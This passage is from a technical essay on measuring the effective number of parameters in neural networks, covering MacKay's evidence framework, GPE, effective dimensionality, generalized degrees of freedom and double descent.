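The sum for γ matches the linearised p_eff, but the full formulas differ. MacKay uses the complete Hessian of the training error, including curvature, in the numerator, while Moody includes curvature only in the denominator. Without weight decay, Moody's count for the one-weight model that moves around a circle is 1/d, where d is the distance of the targets from the centre, while MacKay's γ is 1 for any positive d.

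MacKay's curve-fitting experiments show that redundant parameters can leave the evidence almost unchanged. The data were 37 noisy points on a curve with sharp corners. One model was a sum of smooth bumps of fixed width, spaced evenly along the axis. Beyond about 50 bumps, adding another had almost no effect on the log evidence, because an extra bump among closely packed ones adds no new shapes. With polynomials, each further term allowed curves that varied more sharply, and the log evidence fell steadily after its peak.

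A second, smoother set of points came from a known function with three coefficients. The log evidence was 42.2 for a model of that form and 25.7 for the best neural network, which had 6 hidden units and 19 weights. The network could fit the data, but its prior assigned most of the probability to other curves.

### Re-estimating weight decay and noise

The same γ gives a way to choose λ and the noise variance σ² from the training data. MacKay finds the values at which the evidence is highest, and they satisfy two simple conditions that lead to a loop:

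1. Train the network with the current λ.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues and γ.
3. Set the noise variance to the sum of squared training errors divided by n − γ.
4. Set the prior variance of the weights to the sum of squared weights divided by γ.
5. Set λ to the noise variance divided by the prior variance, and repeat until λ settles.

Step 3 divides by n − γ because each direction that the data determine also absorbs about one unit of noise. This is like dividing by n − 1 when you estimate a variance around a fitted average, except that γ need not be a whole number. Step 4 divides by γ because the prior has already set the remaining weights close to zero, so they give little information about how large weights typically are.

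For example, treat the four-weight network as linear with known noise variance σ² = 1, and let the least-squares weights in the three nonzero directions be 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. Starting from λ = 10, the first pass gives γ = 1.50 and a sum of squared weights of 1.36, so the new λ is 1.10. The second pass gives γ = 2.36 and a sum of 2.15, and λ stays at 1.10.

With a single weight, the conditions can be solved exactly. If the least-squares weight is a, the estimated prior variance is a² − σ²/μ, where σ²/μ is the average squared weight that noise alone would produce. When a² is no larger than σ²/μ, no positive variance satisfies the conditions, and the loop increases λ without limit, shrinking the weight to zero.

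MacKay used this behaviour in the 1993 energy prediction competition, where entrants predicted a building's electricity, cooling water and heating water use. *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes his method, automatic relevance determination, which gives each input its own decay rate. If an input is irrelevant, its decay rate becomes large and its weights shrink. The loop adjusted 28 decay rates at once in networks with 4 to 8 hidden units, and the entry won by a significant margin.

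MacKay then continued training the winning networks with only three decay rates, and in most cases their validation errors rose, by 5% to 30%. Separate rates helped less on the competition's test data, where they lowered the typical error from 71.2 to 64.7 for electricity and from 0.668 to 0.642 for cooling water, but raised it from 0.495 to 0.532 for heating water.

The loop worked better in this competition than the evidence did. MacKay reports that calculating the evidence for whole networks "proved problematic", so he ranked about twenty models per problem by validation error instead.

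### The penalty in GPE and in the evidence

GPE and the log evidence are on different scales. Multiplying GPE by n/(2σ²) turns the training error into the negative log-likelihood, up to a constant, and turns the penalty 2σ²γ/n into γ. On this scale, the GPE penalty for the four-weight network is 2.40.

The log evidence has two penalty terms. The first penalizes the narrowing and is 3.85 in the table above. The second penalizes weights far from zero and equals λ times the sum of squared weights, divided by 2σ². At the most probable λ, step 4 of the loop makes this second term exactly γ/2, or 1.20. If λ = 1 is the most probable value, the total penalty is 5.05.

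MacKay also gives a shorter formula, which assumes that the eigenvalues that matter are all about nλ/γ:

penalty ≈ ½(γ log(n/γ) + γ)

With γ = 2.40 and n = 50, this gives 4.84, close to the full value. The two penalties move apart as n grows, even if γ stays the same:

| Examples | GPE penalty | Evidence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.40 | 4.84 |
| 500 | 2.40 | 7.61 |
| 5,000 | 2.40 | 10.37 |

By this formula, the evidence penalty is larger whenever n exceeds about 2.7γ. The formula is unreliable when n is close to γ, because the relevant eigenvalues are then no longer much larger than λ.

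The evidence and GPE penalize parameters differently because the evidence covers predictions from the first example onwards. It is the probability of the first example, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. After m examples, a model with γ determined parameters has an expected squared error of about σ²(1 + γ/m) on the next one. The excess error lowers the expected log probability by about γ/(2m). Summing these reductions from m = γ to m = n gives about ½γ log(n/γ), the main term of the penalty. GPE has no such term because it concerns only predictions made after training on all n examples.

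Early predictions are relevant to which model probably produced the data, but they can mislead you if you only want good predictions from now on. A model with a poor prior may predict badly at first and still end up predicting best.

MacKay found some independent support for the form of this penalty in a formula that Isabelle Guyon and colleagues had used for the error of classifiers. γ and n appear in the same way in their formula, but they set its two constants by experiment. According to MacKay, Guyon confirmed that these values were close to the Bayesian ones.

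### A hundred networks

MacKay tested the evidence on a hundred networks of varying complexity trained on the same interpolation problem. The networks with the lowest training error did not have the lowest test error. The log evidence, calculated from the training data alone, correlated closely with test error. MacKay calls the correlation "extremely good" but gives no coefficient.

The correlation was much poorer when all the weights shared one decay rate. A shared rate makes the model depend on arbitrary choices of units. If an input is changed from metres to centimetres, the network needs input weights 100 times smaller to compute the same function, while its biases and output weights stay the same. A single λ then penalises the input weights far less than before. If each group of weights has its own λ, the loop can adjust the rate for the input weights and keep the predictions unchanged.

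MacKay had warned that a poor prior could break the link between evidence and test error, and the experiment supports this. He considers such a failure useful because comparing the evidence with the test error shows that something in the model is wrong. By the same reasoning, a high evidence value means little until you check it against test data.

The evidence and test error can also disagree for other reasons. Test error is noisy. In the curve-fitting experiments, the evidence determined the best weight decay to within about a factor of two either way. The values that gave the lowest error on two test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set, fell on either side of that estimate and were further apart than its uncertainty. Two models can also produce the same best-fitting curve, and so have the same test error, while the more flexible one has lower evidence.

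### Single solutions and their copies

MacKay calculated the evidence separately for each trained network. Strictly, the evidence for an architecture is an average over all its possible weights, including every minimum of the training objective. Training finds only some of these minima, and the Gaussian approximation describes the neighbourhood of one at a time. Scoring single solutions is therefore the practical choice, and it fits how people make predictions, which is with the particular network they trained.

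Some of the other minima are easy to include because they are copies of the one that training found. MacKay says to multiply the evidence by the number of equivalent settings. For H tanh units this number is H!·2ᴴ, because the units can be reordered and their signs reversed. With 5 units the factor is 3,840, which adds 8.3 to the log evidence. A sixth unit multiplies the factor by 12 and adds 2.5 more, which offsets part of the penalty for its extra weights.

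The factor is valid only if all these copies are separate peaks. If two units have the same input weights, bias and output weight, swapping them changes no weights, so a 5-unit network with one such pair has only 1,920 distinct copies. If all 5 units are identical, only 32 copies are distinct, and the factor overstates the log evidence by 4.8, which is about as large as the whole penalty in the four-weight example.

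If two units share input weights and a bias but have different output weights, swapping them gives a different point in weight space. But both points lie on the same ridge, because moving output weight from one unit to the other doesn't change the function. The posterior along that ridge is as wide as the prior allows. A broad Gaussian around each point therefore covers much of the same ridge, and counting both points counts the same probability twice. This makes the H!·2ᴴ factor least reliable for networks with many redundant units.

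### Small samples

Marion and Saad (1996), in *Finite-size effects in Bayesian model selection and generalization*, studied a linear problem that the model could represent exactly and found that the λ with the highest evidence did not give the lowest test error. In their simulations, the values chosen by cross-validation correlated more strongly with the best ones than those chosen by maximizing the evidence. With enough inputs, though, maximizing the evidence could be a reliable alternative that takes less computation.

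This result limits MacKay's advice to treat a failure as a sign of a poor model, since a good model can also fail on a small problem. A likely reason is that the loop estimates the typical weight size from only γ effective samples. MacKay gives the resulting uncertainty in log λ as about √(2/γ), assuming the noise variance is well determined. With γ = 2.4 the uncertainty is 0.91, so λ could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction. With γ = 200 it is 0.1, or about 10% in λ. A large number of inputs usually means a large γ, which fits what Marion and Saad found.

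Software based on the loop is still in use. MathWorks' *trainbr* documentation describes a MATLAB training function that minimises a combination of squared errors and squared weights and determines that combination automatically. The function prints an effective number of parameters as it trains. In one run on a network with one input, 20 hidden units and 61 weights, this number fell from 22.1 after 40 passes through the data to 11.9 after 160, while the sum of squared weights fell from 1,164 to 108.

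The effective parameter count that trainbr prints may not describe the network it returns. In a forum post about the R2022b version, *trainbr returns best network by performance not the best regularized*, a user describes a run that ended with roughly 4 effective parameters after about 1,000 passes. The function returned the network from pass 2, which had the best performance score but much weaker regularisation. The user suspected a bug. After the user set the max_fail option to 5, the function returned the network from pass 19, which was much more strongly regularised.

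### Effective dimensionality in deep networks

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied MacKay's sum to modern networks and called it effective dimensionality. They sum μᵢ/(μᵢ + z) over the eigenvalues μᵢ of the Hessian of the training loss, where z is a constant they choose.

In a linear model with p weights and n examples, where p is greater than n, the posterior is provably exactly as wide as the prior in at least p − n directions. The data can therefore determine at most n parameters, whereas the parameter count p can grow without limit.

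To see whether these undetermined directions exist in real networks, they trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points arranged in a two-dimensional spiral pattern. They then moved the weights and looked at the predictions:

- In the 500 directions with the lowest curvature, they moved the weights by a distance of about 10, half the size of the whole weight vector. The network still gave every point the same label.
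- In the 3 directions with the highest curvature, a move of 0.1 changed the boundary between the classes substantially.

They repeated the test on an image classifier with about 62,000 weights, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. When they moved the weights in directions outside the top 200, more than 99% of the predicted labels stayed the same. This held for both training and test images, so the redundancy extended beyond the training set. The test is fairly coarse, since a label can stay the same while the network's confidence in it changes.

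The paper's best-known result concerns double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow. Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18 image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-100, using weight decay. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data almost perfectly, effective dimensionality and test loss both fell as width increased.

A second experiment varied both the width and the depth of convolutional networks. Networks with the same parameter count had quite different test losses. Wide, shallow ones fitted the training data but had high effective dimensionality and high test loss, while deeper ones did better on both. Here are the correlations with test loss, among networks whose training loss was below 0.1:

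| Measure | ResNet18, varying width | Convolutional networks, varying width and depth | ResNet18, 20% of labels corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensionality | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Logarithm of path-norm | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Path-norm | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Sharpness | −0.84 | −0.86 | 0.66 |

Path-norm combines the squared weights along every route from input to output. Sharpness measures how little random noise in the weights it takes to raise the training error by 0.1.

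Effective dimensionality did well in all three experiments, but the logarithm of path-norm did better in two and about equally well in the third. Maddox and colleagues introduced the logarithm themselves, after plain path-norm had done badly. They argue that log path-norm depends heavily on experimental details and gives no insight into why a network generalises. That is a fair reason to prefer effective dimensionality as an explanation, though the correlations alone don't favour it.

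The restriction to low training loss matters because a network that is too small to fit the data can have a low effective dimensionality and a high test loss. GPE accounts for this by adding the training error to the penalty. When every network's training error is near zero, only the penalty separates them, so a ranking by effective dimensionality is close to a ranking by GPE.

Maddox and colleagues also calculated only about 100 of the largest eigenvalues for the large networks, so their estimate could never exceed about 100. They argue that the remaining eigenvalues contribute very little, but there are millions of them, and whether their total contribution is small depends on z. In smaller networks on the spiral data, where they could calculate every eigenvalue, effective dimensionality followed a double descent curve as depth increased. There was no such curve to follow when they varied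 the width.

### Why does the count fall as networks grow?

Wilson uses a linear model to explain why, once there are more weights than examples, adding features lowers the effective dimensionality. The added features spread the signal over more weights, so each weight is less strongly determined.

The last step fails if the features keep their scale and λ stays fixed. Adding a column to X can only raise or preserve the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX, so each term μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ) can only rise or stay the same. With 200 examples, independent standard Gaussian features and λ = 1, the count is about 186 at 200 features and about 199 at 400, although test error falls over this range. Maddox and colleagues report that the count falls in a linear example, which would require the scale of the features or λ to change with model size.

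In the linear model, high test error near p = n comes from directions with very small eigenvalues, where noise adds the most error. Each such direction adds at most one to γ, and less if λ is larger than its eigenvalue. Adding more features increases the smallest eigenvalues, which reduces the error from noise and slightly raises γ.

The argument does not apply directly to neural networks, because a wider network has more features and also learns different ones. The fall that Maddox and colleagues measured in ResNets is consistent with wide networks finding solutions that are less sensitive to changes in their weights. Wilson suggests that such flat solutions take up a larger share of weight space as networks grow, so training finds them more easily, but calls the reason for this preference an open question.

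### Wilson's position and the evidence for large networks

Wilson treats effective dimensionality as a useful intuition and relies on bounds for guarantees. These bounds limit test error to the training error plus a term that grows with the compressed size of the trained network, which takes the place of the parameter count. By one such bound, an image classifier with millions of weights has a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability.

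The prior matters in Wilson's account, as it did in MacKay's experiment. In a well-known textbook example, the evidence is highest for a polynomial of intermediate degree. Wilson attributes this to a prior that treats all coefficients alike. If the prior gives higher powers smaller coefficients, the evidence can favour a polynomial of very high degree, because the extra terms no longer spread probability over wild curves. Adding parameters therefore lowers the evidence only if the prior then gives too much probability to data sets unlike the one observed.

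Wilson also reports that the evidence for a ResNet falls as more of the CIFAR-10 training labels are replaced with wrong ones, even though the network can still fit them. The evidence can therefore be used to distinguish real structure from noise, while the parameter count p cannot, because it is the same in every case.

Other recent work is more cautious about using the evidence to predict test error. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* notes that the evidence can overfit and is sensitive to the choice of prior. The ICLR blog post *On Bayesian Model Selection* compares the evidence with cross-validation and with a conditional version of the evidence, which scores later examples after the model has seen some data. The conditional version drops the early predictions that account for the main term of the evidence penalty. A measure closely related to cross-validation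 was often more reliable, but all of these measures could fail to predict test error in a simple Bayesian linear regression.

### Rescaling the weights

The most serious objection to counts based on the Hessian is that rescaling a ReLU unit's weights changes the counts without changing the network's function. Wilson cites *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) for examples in which flatter solutions do not generalise better.

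Take a single unit with one positive input, so that its output is v·w·x, and let the sum of x² over the examples be 10. At w = v = 1, the eigenvalues are 20 and 0. At w = 10 and v = 0.1, the unit computes the same function, but the eigenvalues are about 1,000 and 0. With λ = 20, the count is 0.50 at the first setting and 0.98 at the second.

The Bayesian reply is that γ compares the data with a stated prior, so it makes no sense to change one without the other. This is right if rescaling means describing the same model in different units. Rewriting the weights in new units then requires rewriting the prior too, so the curvatures from the data and the prior change together and γ stays the same.

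It also works when the network has moved to a different point under the same prior, provided that training with weight decay has converged. The prior favors the first of the two settings above, because the sum of squared weights is 2 there and about 100 at the second. Training with weight decay would move the network from the second setting towards equal weights, where the sum is smallest. The count is then tied to one point for each function, apart from equivalent copies. The exact evidence avoids the problem because it averages over all weights and so does not depend on where training stopped.

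The reply fails for networks trained without weight decay. Gradient descent with small steps keeps w² − v² constant, so weights that start unbalanced stay unbalanced. If you choose λ after training and calculate γ, the result depends partly on the starting weights, even among networks that compute the same function. The reply also fails for networks trained with weight decay but not for long enough, because weight decay may take many steps to balance the weights.

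Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's total input during training, further complicates the count because the network's function no longer depends on the overall size of the weights feeding into each normalised unit. Weight decay can therefore always lower the objective by shrinking these weights, and their final size depends on the step size and the length of training as well as on λ. Halving them makes the corresponding eigenvalues four times larger.

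Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that their measure changes under both kinds of rescaling, and they compare only models with the same form of parameterisation. This restriction is sensible, but a narrow ResNet and a wide one can still have weights on different scales. The correlations they report could therefore partly reflect how weight sizes change with width. One could check this by bringing every network to a common scale before calculating the eigenvalues.

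## Measuring effective size by changing the data

Generalized Prediction Error (GPE) and MacKay's γ both require derivatives of the trained network. You can estimate a similar effective parameter count without derivatives by changing the training targets slightly, retraining, and measuring how much the fitted values move with them.

Take the average of n measurements. If you raise one measurement by δ, the average rises by δ/n, so the fitted value follows its own measurement by a fraction 1/n. The n fractions add up to 1, which is the number of parameters. In 1998 the statistician Jianming Ye used this sum to define generalized degrees of freedom (GDF) for any fitting method:

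GDF = Σᵢ ∂E(ŷᵢ)/∂μᵢ

Here μᵢ is the true mean of target i, ŷᵢ is its fitted value, and E is an average over the noise. Efron had already proposed a form that uses covariances:

DF = (1/σ²) Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The covariance is large if the fit tends to be too high wherever noise pushed the target yᵢ up. With Gaussian noise, the two definitions give the same number.

Efron's form comes from the same comparison with fresh targets as the classical penalty. Because the fitted value is independent of the fresh target, the expected squared errors on the fresh and training targets differ by 2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) at each point, and averaging over the n points gives an optimism of 2σ²DF/n. *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Janson, Fithian and Hastie, 2013) gives this proof, which assumes nothing about the fitting method and does not require the model to be correct. For squared error at the training inputs, DF is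 therefore exactly the number to use in the penalty.

In linear regression the fitted values are Hy, so the covariances add up to σ² times the trace of H. The trace is p, so DF is p, as in the classical derivation.

Neither definition involves the weights, so redundant weights add nothing unless they change the fitted values. In the model w₁x + w₂x, raising target i by δ raises its fitted value by a fraction xᵢ²/Σx² of δ. These fractions add up to 1, although the model has two weights. Duplicated hidden units also add nothing if training finds the same function with or without the copy. With weight decay or early stopping, this is only approximately true, because a pair of copies responds to the data a little more strongly than a single unit.

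### Flipping yes/no labels

You can't shift a yes/no outcome by a small amount, only reverse it. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, adapted Ye's method to such outcomes:

1. Flip k randomly chosen labels out of n, and refit the network.
2. Return to the original labels and flip k others, until every label has had one turn.
3. Repeat the whole pass N times.
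4. For each example, regress its fitted probabilities from all these refits on its labels in the same refits. The slopes add up to the GDF.

With n = 200, k = 20 and N = 100, this takes 1,000 refits. Flipping only a few labels at a time preserves most of the signal in the data.

Zhou and Landsittel compared the GDF with two measures based on the log-likelihood. The cross-validation estimate reverses the reasoning behind AIC by estimating p as the training log-likelihood minus the log-likelihood on held-out data.

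Landsittel and colleagues introduced the null degrees of freedom in 2002. To estimate them, you fit the network to many data sets in which the inputs have no relation to the labels. For each fit, you double the network's gain in log-likelihood over a constant prediction, and then you average the results. In a well-behaved model, this average equals the number of parameters, not counting the constant.

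The main comparison used 200 examples with random labels, 30% of them yes, and networks with one hidden layer. These are some of the results with weight decay λ = 0.01:

| Inputs | Hidden units | Weights | GDF | Null degrees of freedom | Cross-validation estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yes/no | 2 | 9 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2 yes/no | 10 | 41 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 4 yes/no | 10 | 61 | 15.1 | 16.1 | 18.8 |
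| 8 yes/no | 10 | 101 | 124 | 157 | 272 |
| 2 continuous | 10 | 41 | 39 | 47 | 57 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 101 | 178 | 219 | 404 |

Redundant weights added little to the GDF of networks with yes/no inputs. Two yes/no inputs have only four combinations, so any network can make at most four different predictions. The GDF stayed at 3.7 as the network grew from 9 weights to 41. Four yes/no inputs have 16 combinations, and the GDF was 15.1 whether the network had 31 weights or 61.

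Continuous inputs impose no such ceiling. With 8 of them, the 101-weight network had a GDF of 178. Flipping a label moves its fitted probability by at most 1, so the GDF can't go far above n, which was 200 here. A GDF of 178 therefore means that each probability followed its own label about 89% of the way on average. The network had nearly memorised 200 random labels with 101 weights. This is possible because a probability only has to be close to the correct one of two values, which is probably easier than matching an arbitrary number.

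The measures agreed more closely under stronger weight decay. In a network with 2 continuous inputs and 10 hidden units, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the GDF from 39 to 6.6, while the null degrees of freedom fell to 7.1 and the cross-validation estimate to 6.0.

### Is the steadier number the better one?

Zhou and Landsittel prefer the GDF because it varies less and does not depend on a correct likelihood. In the last row of the table, the GDF's standard error is about 1, compared with 57 for the cross-validation estimate.

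Some of that instability reflects how badly the network predicts. The null degrees of freedom imply that its average training loss, in negative log-likelihood per example, was about 0.06. Adding the cross-validation estimate gives a held-out loss of about 2.1, compared with 0.61 for predicting 30% for everyone. The network was confidently wrong on labels it had not seen, and log loss is very large for such errors. An AIC-style penalty with the GDF in place of p would predict a held-out loss of only 0.96. The GDF suits the squared error of the predicted probabilities, where a single wrong prediction adds at most 1 to the error, but it is too small for the log-likelihood of an overconfident network.

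Both measures also depend on how the labels were generated. Zhou and Landsittel also drew labels from a network of the same form as the one they fitted. With 200 examples, 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and λ = 0.01, the cross-validation estimate was 224 lower than with random labels, and the GDF was 1.6 higher. With 1,000 examples, the cross-validation estimate was 58 higher than with random labels, and the GDF was 102 higher.

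The real data came from 189 births, where the task was to predict low birth weight. These figures are for 10 hidden units, with standard errors in brackets:

| Predictors | λ | GDF | Cross-validation estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best subset | 0.01 | 9.3 (0.1) | 8.8 (2.3) |
| All eight | 0.01 | 124.6 (0.6) | 270.2 (25.0) |
| All eight | 0.05 | 86.7 (0.3) | 70.5 (10.4) |
| None | 0.01 | 0.9 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

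The two measures agreed for the predictors that cross-validation had selected and disagreed otherwise. For a model with no predictors, the cross-validation estimate was about 0, and with 2 hidden units it was −0.1, which Zhou and Landsittel attribute to random fluctuation. The correct count is 1, because the model still estimates the overall share of low birth weights. Cross-validation probably missed this parameter because every fold had nearly the same share of yes labels, so leaving one out hardly changed the estimate.

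### Deep networks

Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, estimated degrees of freedom with as little as one extra training run. They wrote each label as a set of zeros and ones, added independent random noise of size 0.00001 to all of them at once, and retrained. Both runs used the same random starting weights and the same order of examples, so that only the noise could change the outputs. They then multiplied each output's change by the noise in its own label, summed the products and rescaled the total. An output's response to the noise in other labels averages out to zero, leaving only its response to its own label.

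For classifiers without hidden layers, the method gave numbers very close to the parameter count, as expected. A small network that learned the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, had 9 weights and 4 degrees of freedom. Gao and Jojic explain this by symmetry among the weights. A simpler explanation is that there were only four training examples. If the network reproduces every target, each output changes by exactly as much as its target, so the degrees of freedom total 4 regardless of the number of weights.

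The larger experiments give better evidence of redundancy. On 5,000 artificial examples in four classes, networks with one to four hidden layers had roughly 100 weights per degree of freedom. Among networks with the same number of weights, deeper ones had fewer degrees of freedom. The same patterns appeared with 50,000 images from each of two standard data sets, though extra layers added more degrees of freedom than they did on the artificial data. Weight decay strongly reduced the degrees of freedom. Dropout had little effect on the artificial data and more on the images.

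Gao and Jojic then replaced p with the measured degrees of freedom in AIC. They ranked the networks by this score and compared the ranking with one from five-fold cross-validation. These are the rank correlations:

| Data | AIC with measured degrees of freedom | AIC with raw parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.99 | −0.67 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99 | −0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.99 | −0.78 |

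AIC with the raw count ranked the digit networks in nearly the reverse order. The comparison doesn't include a ranking by training error alone, so it is hard to tell how much the measured count improved the ranking and how much it was just too small to distort it.

The counts are low partly because of how Gao and Jojic trained the networks. They first trained each layer to reconstruct its inputs without using the labels, and weights set this way don't respond to label noise. Ordinary training from random weights could give higher counts.

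### More degrees of freedom than weights

Janson and colleagues show that a count larger than the number of weights, such as 178 for a network with 101 weights, can also occur in much simpler models. Suppose there are two targets, both with true mean A and noise variance 1. The model can fit one of them exactly but must predict zero for the other, so least squares fits the larger one. With A = 10,000, their simulation gave about 5,630 degrees of freedom, although you would expect between 1 and 2.

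The count is so high because a tiny amount of noise determines which target is larger. When the order changes, one fitted value jumps from about 10,000 to 0 and the other does the reverse. The covariance between targets and fitted values grows in proportion to A, so the count has no upper limit.

Degrees of freedom can also fall as a model becomes more flexible. Janson and colleagues simulated a regression with 50 observations and 15 variables, fitting the best subset of variables of each size. The fits at several smaller sizes had more degrees of freedom than the full model, which had 15. They tried a few random data sets before finding one with a strong effect, so the example doesn't show how common this is.

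Their general theorem covers non-convex models, where a straight line between two possible fits can leave the set of possible fits. For any such model, there is a true mean at which the degrees of freedom grow without limit as the noise shrinks. In the one-weight model that moves around a circle, that mean is the centre, which is equally close to every point on the circle. Moody's count is 1/d at distance d from the centre, so it grows without limit as d falls to zero. The possible fits of a neural network generally form a non-convex set too. In convex models, the degrees of freedom can't exceed the dimension of the set of possible fits, but they can still fall as the model becomes more flexible. This can happen even in ridge regression when you express weight decay as a limit on the size of the weights.

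Jumps also affect how you should measure degrees of freedom. In the example with two targets, a very small change moves the larger target's fitted value by the same amount and leaves the other at zero, so a method that uses tiny changes would give 1 degree of freedom instead of 5,630. People usually justify such methods with Stein's lemma, by which the covariance form equals the average derivative of the fitted values when the noise is Gaussian. *Degrees of freedom for nonlinear least squares estimation* (2014) shows that the lemma does not hold in general for nonlinear least squares. Gao and Jojic used tiny noise and a fixed random seed, so their estimates would miss cases where new data send training to a different minimum. GPE has the same limitation. Flipping labels is a larger change, so it can pick up some of these jumps.

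Despite this objection, the link with optimism holds however strange the model is. In the example, the training error understates the test error by about 2 × 5,630 in total. But the total error is about 100 million, because the model predicts zero for a target near 10,000, so the understatement is only about 0.01% of the error. The figure of 5,630 therefore gives the correct penalty but is misleading as a measure of size. Janson and colleagues object to the name "degrees of freedom" because it suggests a size.

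### Counting at new inputs

Efron's formula, like GPE, assumes the test inputs are the same as the training inputs. As a result, every model that fits its training targets perfectly has exactly n degrees of freedom, however well it predicts on other inputs. Two recent measures use new inputs instead.

*A U-turn on Double Descent* measures the effective parameters of smoothers, methods whose prediction at any input is a weighted sum of the training targets. The measure sums the squared weights for each prediction, averages these sums over a chosen set of inputs, and multiplies by n, the number of training targets. A plain average gives every target the weight 1/n, so it has 1 effective parameter, and averaging the k nearest neighbours gives n/k. Linear regression with p < n parameters has p effective parameters at the training inputs. At new inputs, the measure shows how much noise from the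 training targets reaches the predictions.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, use ordinary linear regression as a yardstick. With d independent Gaussian inputs, its expected gap between test error at new inputs and training error is

σ²(d/n + d/(n − d − 1))

The method measures the gap for any other model and solves for the d that would produce it, which always lies between 0 and n − 1. The "emergent" version uses the real targets, so errors from a wrong model raise the count. The "intrinsic" version trains and tests the model on pure noise, so it measures only the tendency to overfit.

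You can calculate all these numbers for linear regression on independent Gaussian features, with the smallest-weight solution once p exceeds n. For n = 100:

| Features p | Efron's count at training inputs | Smoother count at new inputs | Patil and colleagues' intrinsic count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 102 | 50 |
| 150 | 100 | 204 | 69 |
| 300 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 41 |

Both counts at new inputs fall as features are added beyond n, while Efron's stays at 100. With 50 features, the smoother count at new inputs is 102, so it is not on the same scale as a parameter count, whereas the intrinsic count is 50 by design. The intrinsic count of a model that fits 100 noisy targets perfectly never falls below about 38, because the training error is zero and the gap between test and training error is therefore at least σ².

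Patil and colleagues plotted a similar case, with 100 examples, up to 300 features and a nonlinear true function. Test error showed double descent as the number of features grew. The best model had more features than examples but a fairly low effective parameter count at new inputs.

The method needs estimates of the test error, for example from cross-validation, and of the noise variance before it can give a count. It therefore can't replace a penalty that predicts test error from training error. It converts the measured gap between training and test error into an equivalent number of parameters, which is useful for comparing different kinds of model.

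### Two ways of adding parameters

*A U-turn on Double Descent* re-examines well-known double descent experiments with decision trees, boosting and linear regression. In the tree experiment, the horizontal axis counts the leaves of a single tree until the tree can't grow further, then counts additional trees whose predictions are averaged. Test error followed a U or L shape as leaves increased with the number of trees fixed, and it fell and then leveled off as trees were added with the number of leaves fixed. The second descent began exactly where the experiment switched from leaves to trees, and switching earlier moved or removed the peak in test error.

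Linear regression has a similar but less visible switch at p = n. Beyond that point, the smallest-weight solution is the same as an ordinary regression on n combinations of the features. Extra features improve the combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n. In all three experiments, the smoother count at new inputs stopped rising at the switch, and test error plotted against this count formed a U-shaped curve.

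These experiments left out neural networks, which are not obviously smoothers. But with squared error, each small step of gradient descent changes the predictions by a weighted sum of the current training errors, with weights that come from the Jacobian at that step. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), by Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, adds up these first-order steps over training, so the count can be computed for networks. Each Jacobian depends on the training targets through the earlier steps, so a count that treats the Jacobians as fixed leaves out part of the sensitivity that Ye's definition includes.

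### Comparing features instead of fits

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, distinguish the complexity of a model from the complexity of one function it has learned. A flexible model can produce a simple function, for instance if all its weights are zero. Degrees of freedom describe the learned function and how it responds to the data. Their own measure, feature-similarity complexity, describes the model:

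complexity = 1 − average of cos²(angle between φ(x) and φ(x′))

The average is over pairs of different inputs. For a neural network, φ(x) is the row of the Jacobian for input x. If all the rows point the same way, any change to the weights moves all the outputs in fixed proportion, and the complexity is 0. If the rows are at right angles to each other, each output can move independently, and the complexity is 1.

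Redundant weights can change the measure. Two inputs with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) give a complexity of 0.5. If you duplicate the first weight, the rows become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) and the complexity falls to 0.33, although the model can still produce the same functions. Duplicating both weights instead leaves the complexity at 0.5. The measure is also a number between 0 and 1 rather than a count, so it can't replace p in a penalty.

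Allerbo and Schön illustrate the distinction with two smooth curve fits. The first can bend over short distances but is strongly regularised, while the second can bend only over longer distances but is weakly regularised. The first is the more complex model by feature similarity but the simpler function by effective number of parameters. The effective number of parameters is the relevant measure for correcting training error, because regularisation reduces optimism.

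They also compared the measures on simple models. Feature similarity and Efron's count both rose steadily with the number of inputs in linear regression and with the degree of a polynomial, but only feature similarity was independent of the sample size. The two counts at new inputs peaked where the number of inputs equalled n. For random forests, which average many decision trees, the measures disagreed about what more trees do:

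| Measure | Effect of adding trees |
|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Rises |
| Patil and colleagues' count | Rises |
| Smoother count at new inputs | Falls |
| Efron's count | Rises, then falls |

The disagreement matters for double descent. Allerbo and Schön argue that the counts at new inputs are nearly test errors themselves, so plotting test error against them could never show double descent. For pure noise with variance σ², a smoother's expected test error is exactly σ²(1 + count/n), which supports their argument. The argument is less decisive for real data, where test error also includes error from the model being too simple, which the smoother count does not measure.

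In repeats of the earlier experiments, double descent remained for random forests and for linear regression on random features, whose feature-similarity complexity kept rising. It disappeared for neural networks and boosting, where complexity eventually fell as the models grew. In the original experiment on handwritten digits, the small networks started from the trained weights of slightly smaller ones, while the large networks started from random weights. The second descent began exactly where the starting weights switched from trained to random. In the experiment on photographs of cats and dogs, all the networks started from random weights, and test error still showed double descent against the number of hidden units, but not against complexity.

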